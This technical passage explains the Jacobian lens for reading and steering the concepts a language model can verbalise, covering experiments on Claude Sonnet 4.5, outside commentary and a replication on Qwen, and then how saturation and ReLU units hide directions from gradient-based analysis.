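*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses its averaged Jacobians to build a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens multiplies an activation by its layer's averaged Jacobian, then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to get a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across contexts. Each token also has a lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that most increases that token's average logit before normalisation.

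Averaging is deliberate because it separates a general tendency to say a word from its use in one prompt. It also hides effects that change sign between contexts, as with x² earlier. Suppose an activation that represents rain makes "yes" more likely after the question "Is it raining?" and less likely after "Is it dry?". If both questions are equally common and the two effects are equally strong, the averaged derivative of the "yes" logit is zero, even though the activation matters in both contexts. Averaging JᵀJ instead of J would show that the direction matters, but not which word it promotes.

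Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that the directions the lens finds affect the model's reasoning. The model answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's coordinates along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to "6". Over 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

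To find out how much the lens misses, the researchers built a separate probe for each intermediate concept. They split each probe into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors, which accounted for about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. For these questions, most of the variance outside the lens part had little effect except through lens directions at later layers.

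Other tasks gave a different result. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, so it must keep track of their length. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping the lens vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the lens coordinates, the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model was using information about line length and language that either did not appear in the lens or could not be changed through it.

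The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token position, excluding any for tokens the model was about to output. Removing them over the widest band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarisation and analogies fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a text were almost unaffected. These last three tasks could depend on directions that the lens doesn't read, or on the weaker lens directions that remained.

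The remainder after this removal is not a null space. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so together they may span the entire residual stream. The paper's "J-space" consists of combinations of a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25, and is not a linear subspace. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens vectors do lie mostly in a small subspace, and the lens output is hard to interpret. The model probably uses some of the other directions in those layers, because its later computations build on these early activations. It is unclear whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it.

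### Outside assessments and a replication

Anthropic, which developed the lens, invited outside researchers to comment on the work. Their comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache regard the work as a landmark in consciousness research, while Patrick Butlin and three co-authors find the case for a global workspace inconclusive. The most relevant comments for null directions come from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored the patching study.

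Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a shared working memory, but he considers the lens a crude approximation to it. Averaged Jacobians give noisy directions, and the lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name. He expects the noise to be a bigger problem for interventions than for reading, because removing a noisy direction removes only part of the concept, and steering along it also adds the error. He would use the lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

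Nanda and two junior researchers also tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with 25 prompts of 128 tokens each.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual tasks | replicated, for both reading and intervention |
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
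| Two-step factual questions | some effect, but exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept |
| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | not replicated |

The result for two-step questions may have a simpler explanation. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may overlap, so exchanging one country for another could also exchange their capitals directly. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model.

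Nanda notes that in Anthropic's own comparisons, a lens averaged over 10 prompts worked almost as well as one averaged over 1,000, and even a single prompt gave a respectable lens. The effects that the lens captures therefore seem fairly consistent across contexts. The comparisons don't measure effects that cancel, which would be missing from the average however many prompts were used.

### Saturation

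Even without averaging, gradients can miss a direction that matters for larger changes. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's share is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 10, the share is 0.99995 and its slope is 0.000045. Lowering s by 12 would reduce the share by about 0.0005 according to a first-order estimate, but the share actually falls to 0.12.

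If s lies between 8 and 12 on all the data, the share never drops below 0.9996. The direction that changes s would then contribute almost nothing to a gradient Gram matrix. Patching in values from other inputs would also show almost no effect, because those values of s are all in the flat region. The direction meets Makelov and colleagues' definition of dormant even though the data vary along it. Integrated gradients would reveal the effect of s if the baseline had a low enough s, such as −2, but not if the baseline were another ordinary input.

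With ReLU units, the gradient can be exactly zero along a direction even though a large enough step in that direction changes the output. In the earlier three-unit network, which adds ReLU(x₁ − 10) to the two-unit network, v = (1, −1, 1) is null while all the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), steering along v doesn't change the output up to a strength of 9.5. At a strength of 20, x₁ is 20.5 and the output rises from 2 to 12.5.

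Steering along a null direction proved from the weights, such as one orthogonal to every first-layer weight row, does not change the network's output at any strength. If the direction was found from gradients on data, the analyst has to test changes as large as those the intervention will make, even if ordinary inputs never reach the resulting values.
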